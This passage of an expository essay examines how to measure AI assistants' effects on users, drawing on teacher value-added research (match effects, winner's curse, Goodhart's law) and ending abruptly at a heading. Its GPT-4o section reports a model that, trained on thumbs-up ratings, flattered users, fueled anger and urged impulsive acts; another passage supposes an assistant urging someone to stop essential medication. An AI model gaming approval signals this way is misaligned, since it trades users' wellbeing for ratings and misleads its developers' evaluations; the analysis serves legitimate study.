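In *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) propose a way around this that needs no new experiment. A chatbot chooses its words partly by chance, so the same question could have received a different reply. They call each exchange a micro experiment with one participant. To use these experiments, the company has to log a reply the user could have received but didn't, and how probable it was relative to the one the user saw. If the probabilities aren't available, the researcher can send the same question to the same model several times and count how often the reply has the trait being studied, such as friendliness.

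In the example, the researcher would learn that a homework question has a 20% chance of a friendly reply and a relationship question has an 80% chance. Each friendly reply to a homework question then counts as 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 replies, and each friendly reply to a relationship question counts as 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. The other replies are weighted the same way. After weighting, 45% of people continue in both groups, which is correct. The emulated trial of AI use and depression used similar weights, but its researchers had to estimate the probabilities from survey data about people. Here the probabilities come from the system that made the choice, so the researcher doesn't need to know how the users differ, or even that some questions were about homework.

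The method estimates the effect of friendly replies as the assistant produces them. If those replies also tend to be longer and more flattering, the estimate includes the effects of length and flattery. This estimate is useful to a company deciding whether to make its assistant produce more such replies, but less useful to a psychologist who wants to know the effect of friendliness alone. Kirk and colleagues had the same difficulty because their friendlier versions were also more sycophantic. The researcher also needs access to the exact version of the assistant that produced the original reply, and companies don't always keep old versions.

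### The conversation that came before

Randomly assigning people to a type of chatbot doesn't randomize what the chatbot writes, because its replies depend on what each person says to it. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine an experiment in which a therapist and an internet troll both get a chatbot instructed to be rude. The therapist calms it down within a few messages, while the troll insults it and the exchange gets steadily worse. Both received the same treatment but had very different conversations because of who they already were.

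The experiment can still measure the effect of being assigned the rude chatbot. But a researcher who compares people whose conversations were rude with people whose conversations were polite is largely comparing users who provoke the chatbot with users who calm it down. The same problem applies to a single message. If the chatbot's fifth message is hostile, the user's first four probably contributed to that, and whatever made the user write them may also affect the outcome.

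One remedy is to compare different replies to exactly the same conversation. No two people have the same long conversation, so researchers will rarely find such a comparison in their records, but they can create one by randomizing the next reply or by using the chance variation that Athey and colleagues describe. The model's reply then depends only on the conversation so far and on chance.

A researcher studying the effect of the fifth message is right to adjust for the earlier messages, but adjusting for them would be a mistake if she were studying the effect of the first. Suppose a rude opening makes people angry, and their anger makes the rest of the conversation unpleasant. Comparing only people who were equally angry by the third message would remove the effect she wants to measure. She would have to randomize the opening and not adjust for anything that came after it.

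### What repeated use changes

People also change between conversations. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, study experts who repeatedly get recommendations from an algorithm, such as doctors making diagnoses. They found that only 51 of 274 randomized trials of such help had dealt with the possibility that people adapt to it. They distinguish several effects, which are easiest to see with invented figures for the share of diagnoses a doctor gets right:

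| The doctor's past | Today with the algorithm | Today without it |
|---|---|---|
| Never had the algorithm | 84% | 80% |
| Always had the algorithm | 82% | 75% |

The immediate effect is how much the algorithm changes a doctor's results when she first uses it, here 84 − 80 = +4 points. The habituation effect is how much past use changes her results when she has the algorithm, 82 − 84 = −2, perhaps because she has stopped checking its recommendations. These two effects add up to the global effect, the difference between always having the algorithm and never having it, 82 − 80 = +2. The skilling effect is how much past use changes her results when she doesn't have the algorithm, 75 − 80 = −5. A deactivation experiment would compare 82% with 75% and estimate the algorithm's effect as +7 points.

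A common design randomizes single decisions, so each doctor gets the algorithm's help with about half her patients. If half the exposure causes half the change, her accuracy will be 83% with the algorithm and 77.5% without it. The measured benefit will be 5.5 points, although the hospital would gain only two from adopting the algorithm. Of the 5.5 points, 2.5 come from the algorithm making up for a loss of skill that it caused.

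Wang and Baiocchi recommend dividing people into groups that always have the algorithm, never have it, start at different times or stop at different times. On any given day, researchers can compare long-standing users with people who have just started, and people who have just stopped with people who never began. Google developed a related method for advertising, comparing people who had seen a version for some time with people seeing it for the first time. Wang and Baiocchi's design assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial, which is reasonable for a fixed diagnostic tool but difficult to arrange for a commercial assistant. It also requires withholding the algorithm from one group for the whole trial.

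### Why many small effects don't make a year

If a company estimates the effect of every reply in millions of logged conversations and adds them up, the sum can be completely wrong even if each estimate is right. Suppose a student works on 100 problems over a year and will pass the exam if she solves at least 20 of them herself. When she asks for help, the assistant gives either a hint, in which case she solves the problem, or the full answer, in which case she doesn't. It currently gives hints half the time and full answers the other half, and she solves 50.

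An experiment that randomizes one reply would find no effect on whether the student passes. If she gets a full answer instead of a hint, she solves 49 problems instead of 50 and still passes. The same is true for each of the 100 replies, so the effects sum to zero. But if the assistant gave full answers all year, she would solve none and fail. The micro experiments miss this effect because each changes only one reply, and the rest of the year is enough for her to pass.

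Replies can also reinforce each other. A hundred flattering answers may convince someone that their friends are unreasonable, even if one answer alone would do nothing. And adding up effects on whether a person continues a conversation can't give the effect on their loneliness months later, because loneliness is a different outcome.

Everyone in these reply-level experiments has an assistant, so the experiments also can't show whether people would have been better off working without one. To estimate the effect of a year's use, researchers have to assign people to use one version, another version or no assistant for a year, then measure how they are doing at the end. Reply-level experiments can help researchers decide which versions to test this way.

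## When the effect depends on who is matched with what

An average effect can mislead when an assistant suits some people better than others. Suppose half of a company's staff are novices and half are experts, and two assistants raise their scores on a test of work quality by these amounts, compared with having no assistant:

| | Novices | Experts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | +4 | 0 | +2 |
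| Assistant B | 0 | +4 | +2 |

A randomized trial of each assistant would find the same average gain of 2 points. But if the company gave A to the novices and B to the experts, everyone would gain 4. The extra 2 points come from match effects, the part of an effect that depends on which person is paired with which assistant.

Now suppose each staff member chooses the assistant that suits them. A's users gain 4 points and so do B's. Those gains are real for the people who chose each assistant, but a person picked at random would gain only 2 points on average from either. If the company dropped A and moved everyone to B, the novices would lose all 4 of their points, but a researcher who scored each assistant by its own users' progress would rate the two equal and predict no change. If the novices had instead chosen B and the experts A, both assistants would have seemed useless.

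### Match effects in a value-added model

The standard value-added model gives each teacher a single effect, μ<sub>j</sub>, which is the same for every pupil. To allow for match effects, a statistician adds a term that varies with the pupil. With one characteristic, the model becomes:

*effect of teacher j on pupil i = μ<sub>j</sub> + δ<sub>j</sub>z<sub>i</sub>*

Here z<sub>i</sub> is how far the pupil's earlier test score was above or below average, in standard deviations, and δ<sub>j</sub> is how much the teacher's effect changes with each additional standard deviation. A teacher with μ = 0.05 and δ = −0.10 adds 0.15 to the score of a pupil who started one standard deviation below average, but takes 0.05 off the score of a pupil who started one standard deviation above.

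To estimate δ, the statistician needs records of the teacher with different kinds of pupils. If the teacher has only ever taught pupils who started one standard deviation above average, the statistician can work out that μ + δ is −0.05 but not what δ is, because a teacher with μ = −0.05 and δ = 0 would have the same results. Likewise, if only novices used assistant A and only experts used B, the statistician could not tell how the novices would do with B, even with data on millions of users.

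Ahn, Aucejo and James (2025), in *The Importance of Student-Teacher Matching*, estimated a model of this kind for fourth- and fifth-graders in North Carolina. They let each teacher's effect vary with pupils' earlier scores, sex, race, family poverty and command of English, and with some combinations of these. The model compares pupils within the same class, so a classroom aide who helps everyone equally will inflate the teacher's μ but not her δ. But an aide who helps only the children learning English will make the teacher seem unusually good at teaching them. Sorting can also cause bias, if a teacher known for helping struggling pupils attracts the ones with the most determined parents.

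Match effects accounted for 12% of the variance in teachers' effects in math and 27% in reading. They were about the same size in both subjects, with a standard deviation of around 0.08, but their share was larger in reading because teachers differ less in their general effect on reading. The typical teacher therefore adds about 0.16 more for a well-matched pupil (one standard deviation above her average effect) than for a poorly matched one (one standard deviation below). Pupils' earlier scores explained about three-quarters of the variation in match effects. The choice of teacher also mattered more for pupils who had started behind. In reading, the standard deviation of teachers' effects was 0.171 for pupils one standard deviation below average and 0.128 for those one above.

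Ahn and colleagues detected no forecast bias in their scores, but they could test only a teacher's total effect, so the result does not show that the match part is right. Match effects are also slow to learn, partly because schools tend to give a teacher similar pupils every year. Once a math teacher had taught 100 pupils, the remaining variance in the estimate of her total effect had fallen by about 70%, but the variance in the match part had fallen by only about 30%.

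### What better matching could achieve

Ahn and colleagues estimate that average scores would rise by 0.023 standard deviations in math and 0.019 in reading if every school moved its existing teachers to the classes that suited them best. They estimate that moving teachers between schools in the same district would raise scores by 0.054 in math and 0.047 in reading. For comparison, they cite an estimate that ten more days of school would add 0.017 in math and 0.008 in reading.

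These gains assume that whoever assigns the teachers knows their true match effects. The researchers drew plausible values for every teacher, found the best assignment for those values, and averaged the gains over 1,000 draws. A real district would have to choose one assignment using uncertain estimates, so it would gain less. It might gain much less, because data from 100 pupils removes less than a third of the uncertainty about a teacher's match effects.

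Match effects also influence which teachers appear ineffective. Among reading teachers in the bottom 5%, 29% would have left that group if they had taught the best-suited class in their school, and 65% if they had taught the best-suited class in their district. These figures overstate the role of bad luck in low rankings because they hold the cutoff fixed, and the cutoff would rise if every teacher had a better-suited class.

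Teachers may also suit a school for unrecorded reasons, such as the principal's style of leadership. Laverde, Mykerezi and colleagues (2026), in *Match Effects and the Gains from Alternative Job Assignments*, estimated both kinds of match effect for 823 teachers in a large district in the American Midwest. A teacher one standard deviation better in general raised math scores by 0.12. A match one standard deviation better on recorded characteristics raised them by 0.08, and an unrecorded match with the school one standard deviation better raised them by 0.07. If the two kinds of match are unrelated, their combined standard deviation is √(0.08² + 0.07²), or about 0.11, almost as large as that of general effectiveness.

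A teacher may work at a school because she does well there, which makes it hard to separate her general effectiveness from her match with the school. Laverde and colleagues therefore used the driving time between teachers' homes and schools. Teachers tend to prefer a short commute, so similar teachers end up in different schools partly because of where they live. The method assumes that the commute affects pupils only by influencing where a teacher works. This assumption would fail if long drives left teachers too tired to prepare lessons.

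The teachers did not sort themselves as well as the staff in the opening example, who chose the right assistant. Teachers who were better with pupils below the state's proficiency standard tended to work in classes with more proficient pupils. Those most effective with Black or Hispanic pupils did tend to teach more of them, but this only partly made up for the mismatch on proficiency. People who choose their own assistants may not choose well either, especially if they judge an assistant by how pleasant it is.

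Laverde and colleagues estimate that the best reassignment would raise average scores by 0.13 standard deviations without dismissing anyone or giving any teacher a job she liked less. Higher-achieving and White pupils would gain the most. About 70% of the gain would come from unrecorded match effects, 26% from giving generally better teachers larger classes, and about 4% from matching on recorded characteristics. The last share is small because classes are mixed, so even a teacher who is excellent with struggling pupils must also teach the others. As in North Carolina, the calculation assumes a fully informed planner. This assumption is especially strong for unrecorded match effects, because the planner would have to know how well a teacher would do in a school where she had never worked.

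An AI assistant talks to one person at a time and can serve any number of people, so mixed classes and limited places would not prevent a company from giving each user the version that suits them best. The company would, however, have difficulty finding out which version that is.

### The winner's curse

A company could divide its users into a few broad types or many narrow ones. Narrow types can capture more of the differences between people, but each contains fewer users, so the estimates are noisier. When the company then picks the version that looks best for each type, it tends to pick one whose estimate is too high by chance. The estimated advantage of the chosen version is therefore too large on average, an error known as the winner's curse.

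Suppose a company tests two assistants on 640 users each. Outcomes have a standard deviation of 10 points. The assistants are equally good on average, but which one is better varies by type. With four types, based on users' earlier skill, the true difference between the assistants has a standard deviation of 2 points across types. Dividing users further, by age or occupation for example, reveals only slightly more variation, and the standard deviation rises to 2.12 points with 16 types and 2.19 with 64. The company gives each type the assistant that did better in the test. On average, it gets these results, compared with giving everyone the same assistant:

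| Types | Users of each assistant per type | Standard error of each comparison | Gain the company expects | Gain it actually gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 160 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 16 | 40 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 64 | 10 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

The expected gain more than doubles as the types get narrower, while the actual gain falls by almost half. If the true differences follow a normal distribution, the two gains are related by the same kind of factor that statisticians use to shrink teachers' scores:

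*actual gain = expected gain × variance of true differences ÷ (variance of true differences + noise variance)*

With 64 types, the variance of the true differences is 4.8 and the noise variance is 20, so the factor is 4.8 ÷ 24.8, or 0.19. Shrinking the estimates would give the company a realistic forecast of 0.4 points, but the company would still have given many users the wrong assistant. It could do better by pulling each narrow type's estimate towards the estimate for the broader type it belongs to. Testing the finished assignment on new users would also reveal the exaggeration, because the luck that influenced the choices would not recur.

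In *Welfare Added?*, Eastmond, Ricks and colleagues (2026) found that this problem limits how finely a school system should match teachers to pupils. The best assignments distinguished pupils only by their earlier achievement. Considering teachers' effects on several outcomes, instead of only math, helped more than dividing pupils into more types. After correcting for the winner's curse, they estimate that these assignments would raise the present value of pupils' earnings by $3,000 on average. Lower-achieving pupils would gain 66% to 142% more than under simpler policies, such as replacing the teachers with the lowest scores.

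The narrowest type is a single person. A company could give one person assistants A and B in alternating weeks and compare her results, assuming that one week's assistant doesn't affect the next week's work. If her weekly results vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between her averages after ten weeks with each assistant has a standard error of 10 × √(2 ÷ 10), or about 4.5. That is larger than the 4-point match effect in the opening example. Reducing the standard error to 2 would take 50 weeks with each assistant, and both would probably have changed by then.

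### Novices and experts in customer service

The best-known evidence that AI affects different workers differently comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025). It studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer, a large software company, gradually introduced a tool that suggested replies during online chats. Agents could edit or ignore the suggestions. On average, the tool increased the number of problems they resolved per hour by 15%.

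With the tool, the least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth did not improve significantly. The most skilled agents resolved a slightly smaller share of their customers' problems and got slightly lower satisfaction scores. Agents with two months' experience who had the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the tool passed on the methods of the best agents, which would help novices but teach the best agents little. The less skilled agents did start to write more like the skilled ones. During outages, agents who had used the tool were still more productive than before they got it, so they had probably learned something from it.

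Managers decided who would get the tool and when, so this was not a randomized trial. Regression to the mean may also distort the results by skill, because more ordinary results tend to follow unusually good or bad ones. An agent who gets the tool after a few bad months would probably improve without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether the best third of agents got worse after receiving the tool, as regression to the mean would predict, and found that all three skill groups improved. A large error is therefore unlikely, but the general improvement could hide a smaller one.

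The results by experience are more convincing in this respect, because how long someone has worked at a company doesn't depend on luck. Agents in their first month gained about 0.7 resolutions per hour, while those with more than a year's experience gained nothing. But the tool used GPT-3, a far weaker model than today's, and a stronger assistant might help experienced agents more.

The Chinese online retailer Alibaba later ran a randomized experiment with a similar tool, which suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution at the start of each chat. The experiment ran for four weeks in early 2024 and included 5,940 customer-service agents, all with less than a year's experience. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI in Action* that access to the tool raised customers' ratings by an average of 0.042 on a scale from 1 to 5 and shortened chats by about 1%.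 It did not change how often customers came back with the same problem within three days, so there was no sign that the agents solved more problems.

Ni and colleagues divided the agents into fifths by the ratings they received in the four weeks before the experiment. Access to the tool appeared to raise the ratings of the lowest fifth by 0.81 points and lower those of the highest fifth by 0.28.

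These figures are hard to reconcile with the overall effect of 0.042. The effects for the second and third fifths were 0.19 and 0.08, and the effect for the fourth was not significant. If the fourth effect was zero, the five effects average 0.16, almost four times the overall effect. The fifths may not have equal weight in the overall estimate, but the discrepancy would disappear only if the lowest fifth made up about 6% of the data. The estimates also imply that if the lowest-rated agents used the suggestions in every chat, their ratings would rise by 2.1 points, more than half the range of the scale.

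Regression to the mean could have produced some of this pattern. An agent who happened to get many angry customers before the experiment would fall into the lowest fifth and then recover with or without AI. Random assignment solves the problem if researchers compare agents with and without the tool within each fifth, because both groups recover equally. But if they compare each fifth with the trend for all agents, the recovery of the lowest fifth will look like a benefit of AI, and the decline of the highest fifth will look like harm. Researchers can reduce the risk by grouping agents by their ratings from one month and using ratings from another month as the baseline.

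Other evidence also suggests that the tool hindered the best agents. It made their replies 8.6% slower, and more customers came back within ten minutes. Ni and colleagues did not use these measures to divide the agents, so regression to the mean is less likely to explain these results. Ni and colleagues suggest that the tool disrupted the routines of agents who were handling several chats at once. The experiment is therefore good evidence of a small average benefit and some evidence that weaker agents gained more, but its estimates of how much more are probably too large.

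### Why novices don't always gain most

In other studies, stronger or longer-term users showed larger effects. The stronger students in Sierra Leone gained most from lessons with Gemini, and people with older ChatGPT accounts became less lonely when they gave up AI. These results don't contradict the call-center study, because the people, tasks and outcomes differed.

One possible explanation is that the assistants require different levels of knowledge from their users. A customer-service tool writes a reply that a novice can send at once. A tutor that mostly asks questions, as Gemini did in Sierra Leone, may be more useful to students who already know enough to answer them. The call-center study also measured agents' performance with the tool, while the students took their test without the tutor.

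Which group gains most can also depend on whether gains are measured in absolute or percentage terms. In the call center, the least skilled agents gained about 0.5 resolutions per hour, a 36% increase. The same gain would be 17% for an agent who already resolved three problems an hour. Scales with a maximum create a similar problem, because an agent whose average rating is 4.8 out of 5 can gain at most 0.2 points, however useful the tool is. Researchers should therefore report each group's starting level and its gain in the original units.

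### How many people it takes

Detecting a difference between groups usually takes a much larger trial than detecting an average effect. Suppose an outcome has a standard deviation of 10 points, and researchers randomly assign half the participants to use an assistant. They want an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant result:

| What they want to detect | Participants needed |
|---|---|
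| An average effect of 2 points | About 800 |
| An effect 2 points larger in one half of users than in the other | About 3,100 |
| An effect 1 point larger in one half than in the other | About 12,500 |
| An effect 2 points larger in a particular tenth of users than in the rest | About 8,700 |

Each half has half the participants, so the variance of its estimated effect is twice that of the overall estimate. Subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again, so the trial needs four times as many people to detect a difference as large as the average effect. If the difference is half that size, the trial needs sixteen times as many. The opening example is unusually favorable because the difference between novices and experts (4 points) is twice the average effect (2 points), so the same 800 people would be enough to detect either.

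Researchers who test many groups are also likely to find false differences. Even if an assistant affects everyone equally, 20 independent comparisons have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result at the 5% level (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>). Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing a few comparisons in advance, but then they may miss a difference in a group they didn't think to test.

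The emulated trial of AI use and depression used causal forests to search for such groups. The software builds a tree by splitting participants on one characteristic, such as whether they are over 40, choosing the split that produces the largest difference in estimated effects. It then splits each part again. A forest averages many trees, each built from a random part of the data, to predict the effect on a person with given characteristics. This can reveal combinations of characteristics for which the effect differs, such as being young and living alone. To limit the winner's curse, the software can use some participants to choose the splits and others to estimate the effects.

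However, a causal forest can't make up for a small sample, which was the problem in that trial. If people chose whether to use AI, a forest may also pick out the group in which users and non-users differed most to begin with.

### Rare harm behind an average of zero

An assistant can seriously harm a few people while barely changing the average outcome. Suppose that out of 1,000 users, two become 50 points more depressed on a scale from 0 to 100, and the other 998 become 0.1 points less depressed. The harm adds up to 100 points and the benefit to 99.8. The average effect is therefore almost zero, and even a perfectly precise estimate of it would not reveal the two people who were harmed.

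Researchers can look for rare harm more directly by counting severe events, such as suicide attempts or admissions to a psychiatric hospital, but this still takes a very large trial. If 2 in 1,000 people would have such a crisis in a year without an assistant, and 4 in 1,000 would with one, a trial would need about 12,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Most of the trials of well-being had far fewer participants.

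If a small trial records no severe events, that is only weak evidence that such events are rare. When none of 300 users has a crisis, the 95% confidence interval for the crisis rate still extends to about 1%, which is roughly 3 divided by the number of users. For a product with ten million users, 1% would be 100,000 people.

Many trials also exclude the people most at risk. Researchers have good ethical reasons not to assign a chatbot to someone who is psychotic or suicidal. But if an assistant harms only these people, even a very large trial that excludes them will miss the harm. Vulnerable people who do join may also be more likely to drop out.

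Individual cases can help show how harm happens. If a conversation log shows an assistant urging someone to stop taking essential medication, and the person stops the same day, that is good evidence that the assistant's urging caused them to stop, even without a control group. But cases alone do not show how common the harm is, or whether the assistant prevents more crises than it causes. If a company has many millions of users, some of them will have crises even if its assistant causes none.

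A company could learn more by randomizing protection instead of exposure. For example, it could give a random half of its users a new safeguard that directs people in distress to a crisis line, then count severe events in both groups. Nobody would lose a protection they already had, vulnerable users would be included, and the company could enroll enough people to detect a small change in risk. It would need to count severe events even among people who stop chatting, because otherwise a safeguard that drove distressed users to another product would seem to have helped them.

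## What happens when scores are used to reward

Most of the research on teachers' value-added scores comes from school districts where little depended on them. Once districts used the scores to decide bonuses and dismissals, teachers had a reason to raise them in any way they could. Companies that train assistants on users' ratings face a similar problem, because training makes a model more likely to produce whatever earns a high rating.

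### Right about a group, unreliable about a teacher

In the dispute over teachers, people often failed to separate the claim that value-added is informative on average from the claim that it is accurate enough to judge one teacher. The first can be true when the second is false, either because the scores have lasting errors, as in the earlier table of four teachers, or because of noise alone.

Suppose a district with 2,000 teachers dismisses the 100 with the lowest scores. Assume that sorting doesn't bias the scores, teachers' true effects have a standard deviation of 0.14, each teacher has one class of 25 pupils a year, and the noise is as large as Chetty and colleagues found in New York. With three years of results, the district would dismiss teachers whose pupils score about 0.24 lower on average than a typical teacher's. Replacing them would clearly help pupils, but only about 55 of them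 would be among the 100 least effective, or about 37 if the district used a single year. Hardly any of those chosen with three years of data would be better than average, so the usual mistake would be to dismiss a weak teacher and keep a weaker one. Shrinkage wouldn't help, because it leaves the order of equally reliable scores unchanged.

Schochet and Chiang (2013), in *What Are Error Rates for Classifying Teacher and School Performance*, estimate that the error rate for comparing an elementary school teacher with the average is about 25% with three years of data and 35% with one. A district that dismisses fewer teachers will wrongly dismiss fewer good ones but keep more bad ones.

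The American Statistical Association's *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment* (2014) became central to the dispute. It supported careful use of the models, for example to compare the average scores of teachers from different training programs. But it warned that individual scores have large standard errors, that rankings are unstable, and that the models typically measure correlation, not causation. It also reported that teachers account for about 1% to 14% of the variation in test scores.

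That last figure is a share of variance, so a standard deviation of 0.14 in teachers' effects corresponds to 0.14², or about 2%. Differences of that size still produced Chetty and colleagues' estimate of $250,000 per classroom. The association says the figure doesn't mean that teachers have little effect.

In *Discussion of the American Statistical Association's Statement (2014) on Using Value-Added Models* (2014), Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff agreed with the association about the danger of rankings. They wrote that it "appropriately warns" of unintended consequences, in a passage quoted in *KrazyTA Deconstructs VAM and ASA* (2014) by Diane Ravitch, an education historian and critic of value-added. A commentary excerpted in Ravitch's *The Holes in the Chetty et al VAM Study* (2014) disputes other parts of the reply, mainly whether the scores measure causal effects and how much sorting biases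 them. The two sides were closer on the danger of rankings, and Chetty and colleagues have also called for research on whether high-stakes use would make the scores less informative.

### Dismissals in Washington

In 2009, the public schools in Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, an evaluation system that gave each teacher a yearly score from 100 to 400. *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance* (Dee and Wyckoff, 2013) explains that the district dismissed teachers who scored below 175 once, or between 175 and 249 two years in a row. A score of 350 or more could bring a bonus of up to $25,000, and a second such score brought a permanent raise.

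Dee and Wyckoff compared teachers who scored just under 250 with those just over it. A difference of a point or two is largely luck, so the groups should be alike except that one faced dismissal. The threat had no clear effect in the first year. In the second year, when the district had begun dismissing teachers, the threat increased the share who left voluntarily by 11 percentage points, from about 20%. Those who stayed scored 12.6 points higher the following year, or 0.27 standard deviations.

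This outcome is the same score that the district was rewarding, so a higher score could mean better teaching, better lessons only when an observer was in the room, or lenient scoring by a principal who didn't want to get a colleague fired. Outside experts carried out two of the five formal observations, which limits the principal's influence. The What Works Clearinghouse (2014), a federal service that reviews education research, found that the 2013 paper lacked the information needed to check whether the groups had started out alike. Dee and Wyckoff report that teachers' recorded characteristics were generally similar on either side of the threshold.

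Pupils' results are more direct evidence. The Slow Boring article *D.C.'s teacher compensation reform is working* describes a 2017 study by Melinda Adnot, Dee and colleagues, which found that reading results rose by 0.14 standard deviations when a low-rated teacher left.

But IMPACT is weak evidence for value-added in particular. About 83% of general-education teachers had no value-added score, because they taught subjects or grades without suitable tests, and were scored mostly on classroom observations. Dee and Wyckoff's results held when they excluded teachers with value-added scores. Earlier experiments that paid teachers only for test results had mostly found no benefit, including one in Nashville with bonuses of up to $15,000. After Washington gave value-added less weight, *Is Effective Teacher Evaluation Sustainable?* (Dee, James and Wyckoff, 2019) still found that the threat of dismissal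 made low-scoring teachers more likely to leave or improve.

The response also varied between teachers. In *Learning from teacher evaluations that work*, Blazar (2025) reports that the threat improved the scores of early-career White teachers by 0.6 standard deviations but had no effect on early-career Black teachers. Blazar suggests that people respond less to an incentive when they expect to fail.

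### A secret formula in Houston

Houston relied on value-added more directly. From 2012 to 2014, pupils' results counted for half of a teacher's evaluation, and where possible the district measured them with EVAAS, a model owned by the software company SAS. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. It defined these as teachers whose value-added score, divided by its standard error, was −2 or lower.

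This index partly measures how much data the district has on each teacher. Suppose two teachers each lower results by 0.10. One has a standard error of 0.06 and an index of −1.7. The other has taught more pupils, so her standard error is 0.04 and her index is −2.5. Only she counts as ineffective, although both teachers have the same effect.

The teachers' union sued. SAS treated its formula as a trade secret, and the district did not check the scores. Rothstein, the union's expert, couldn't reproduce the scores even with far more access to the computer code than a teacher would get. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas found ample support for the claim that teachers had no fair way to show that their scores contained errors. The court treated whether SAS had calculated a score correctly as a separate question from whether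 the score measured good teaching, so its finding on secrecy is not evidence that value-added is inaccurate. Publishing the formula wouldn't have shown that value-added was accurate, either.

The district and the teachers' union settled that October, as Loewus (2017) reports in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores the teachers could not independently test or challenge.

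### The national result

Washington and Houston are single districts, but Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues (2025), in *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale*, estimated the effect of evaluation reform nationwide, using differences in when states introduced it. They found no average effect on pupils' achievement or on how far pupils went in school. Their estimates rule out an average gain in achievement as small as 0.017 standard deviations, about what ten more days of school would add in math.

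The average may hide differences between states. The Hechinger Report, describing an earlier version of the study, says that pupils did better in about six states and worse in another six. Some variation of this kind would appear by chance even if the reforms had no effect in any state.

The scores could still have contained information despite this result. Most states with new systems hardly changed the share of teachers they rated less than effective, according to Education Next, so many of the weakest teachers probably faced no consequences. In the 2023 version of their paper, Bleiberg and colleagues also point to political opposition and to states' failure to raise pay to make up for less secure jobs. The study is strong evidence that a typical state gained very little by adopting these reforms, but much weaker evidence about what a state would gain if it acted on the scores.

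### How a reward changes what a score measures

Suppose a teacher's effect on this year's test has two parts, learning that lasts and gains from drilling test questions that soon vanish. Before anything depends on the scores, the lasting part has a standard deviation of 0.10 across teachers, the drilling part has one of 0.05, and the two are unrelated. For each additional point of value-added, the lasting gain is on average:

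*0.10² ÷ (0.10² + 0.05²) = 0.8 points*

The district then starts paying for high scores. Some teachers drill a great deal and others refuse, so the standard deviation of the drilling part rises to 0.15:

*0.10² ÷ (0.10² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.31 points*

A teacher who scores 0.20 above average used to produce a lasting gain of 0.16 and now produces only 0.06. Nobody has cheated, and the scores still correctly measure teachers' effects on this year's test. Random assignment of classes would reveal no forecast bias, because drilling does raise the results. Researchers would have to look at a later outcome, or at a test that teachers had no reason to drill for, to see that the scores had become less useful.

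If every teacher drilled more by the same amount, the ranking would be as informative as before, but the district would mistake the general rise in scores for learning. If drilling took time from better lessons, the teachers with the highest scores could become the worst teachers in the long run. A measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target, a problem often called Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart.

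The American Statistical Association argued that studies of value-added scores took place where the stakes were low, so they don't necessarily predict how well the scores would work if teachers' pay and jobs depended on them.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into a related problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes replies like the highly rated ones more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give in ChatGPT.

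Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test. Such tests compare versions by thumbs ratings, people's choices between two replies, and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the new version, and the company's automated evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the new version because of the positive signals from users.

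OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Two days later, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the problem, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version. The company calls releasing the update "the wrong call".

People may have preferred the new version, as the A/B test indicated. But thumbs ratings were used both to train the model and to test it, so a model that had become better at winning approval would do well on the test whether or not it had become more useful. Dee and Wyckoff's study has a similar weakness, since it measures the effect of rewarding a score partly by that same score.

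OpenAI is less sure about the cause. The update combined several changes, including ones to memory and to how recent the model's information was, and each had looked beneficial separately. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the shift larger. It doesn't report training a version without the thumbs signal, which would have isolated that signal's effect. It also doesn't report how users fared afterwards, so the episode can't be used to estimate how much harm the flattery did.

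### What carries over to assistants

Suppose a company's records show that people who gave high ratings in their first month tended to be better off a year later. The company might then use ratings as a surrogate for that later outcome. Ratings may have predicted the outcome because earlier versions of the model earned high ratings mainly by being useful. But training a model on ratings encourages anything that raises them, including flattery, which may do nothing for people a year later or may harm them. The earlier relation between ratings and outcomes may no longer hold after such training, so the company has to estimate it again.

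Scores used as rewards can still reflect how much a system helps people. A programmer who runs the code before rating it will mostly reward code that works, so training on her ratings should produce more working code. Scores are more likely to become misleading when people can't check what they are rating, such as an answer about whether they were right to end a friendship.

Training can also change an assistant faster than bonuses change a school system. Each teacher decides whether to drill students, and some won't, but a company changes one model and releases it to everyone. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the update.

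In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with appeal that wears off, as the friendlier models' appeal did in Kirk and colleagues' trial. But someone can be satisfied for a year with an assistant that has left them worse at writing. If OpenAI trains on long-term satisfaction, it will also have to check whether satisfaction still predicts what it did before the training.

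OpenAI later promised to test models for sycophancy before releasing them, and to block a release over behavior problems even if A/B tests look good. These checks concern what the model writes. The company's Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite comes closer to measuring long-term effects because it follows students for months. But its conversation scores would have the same problem as ratings if OpenAI trained models to raise them.

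### Whether an imperfect measure is better than none

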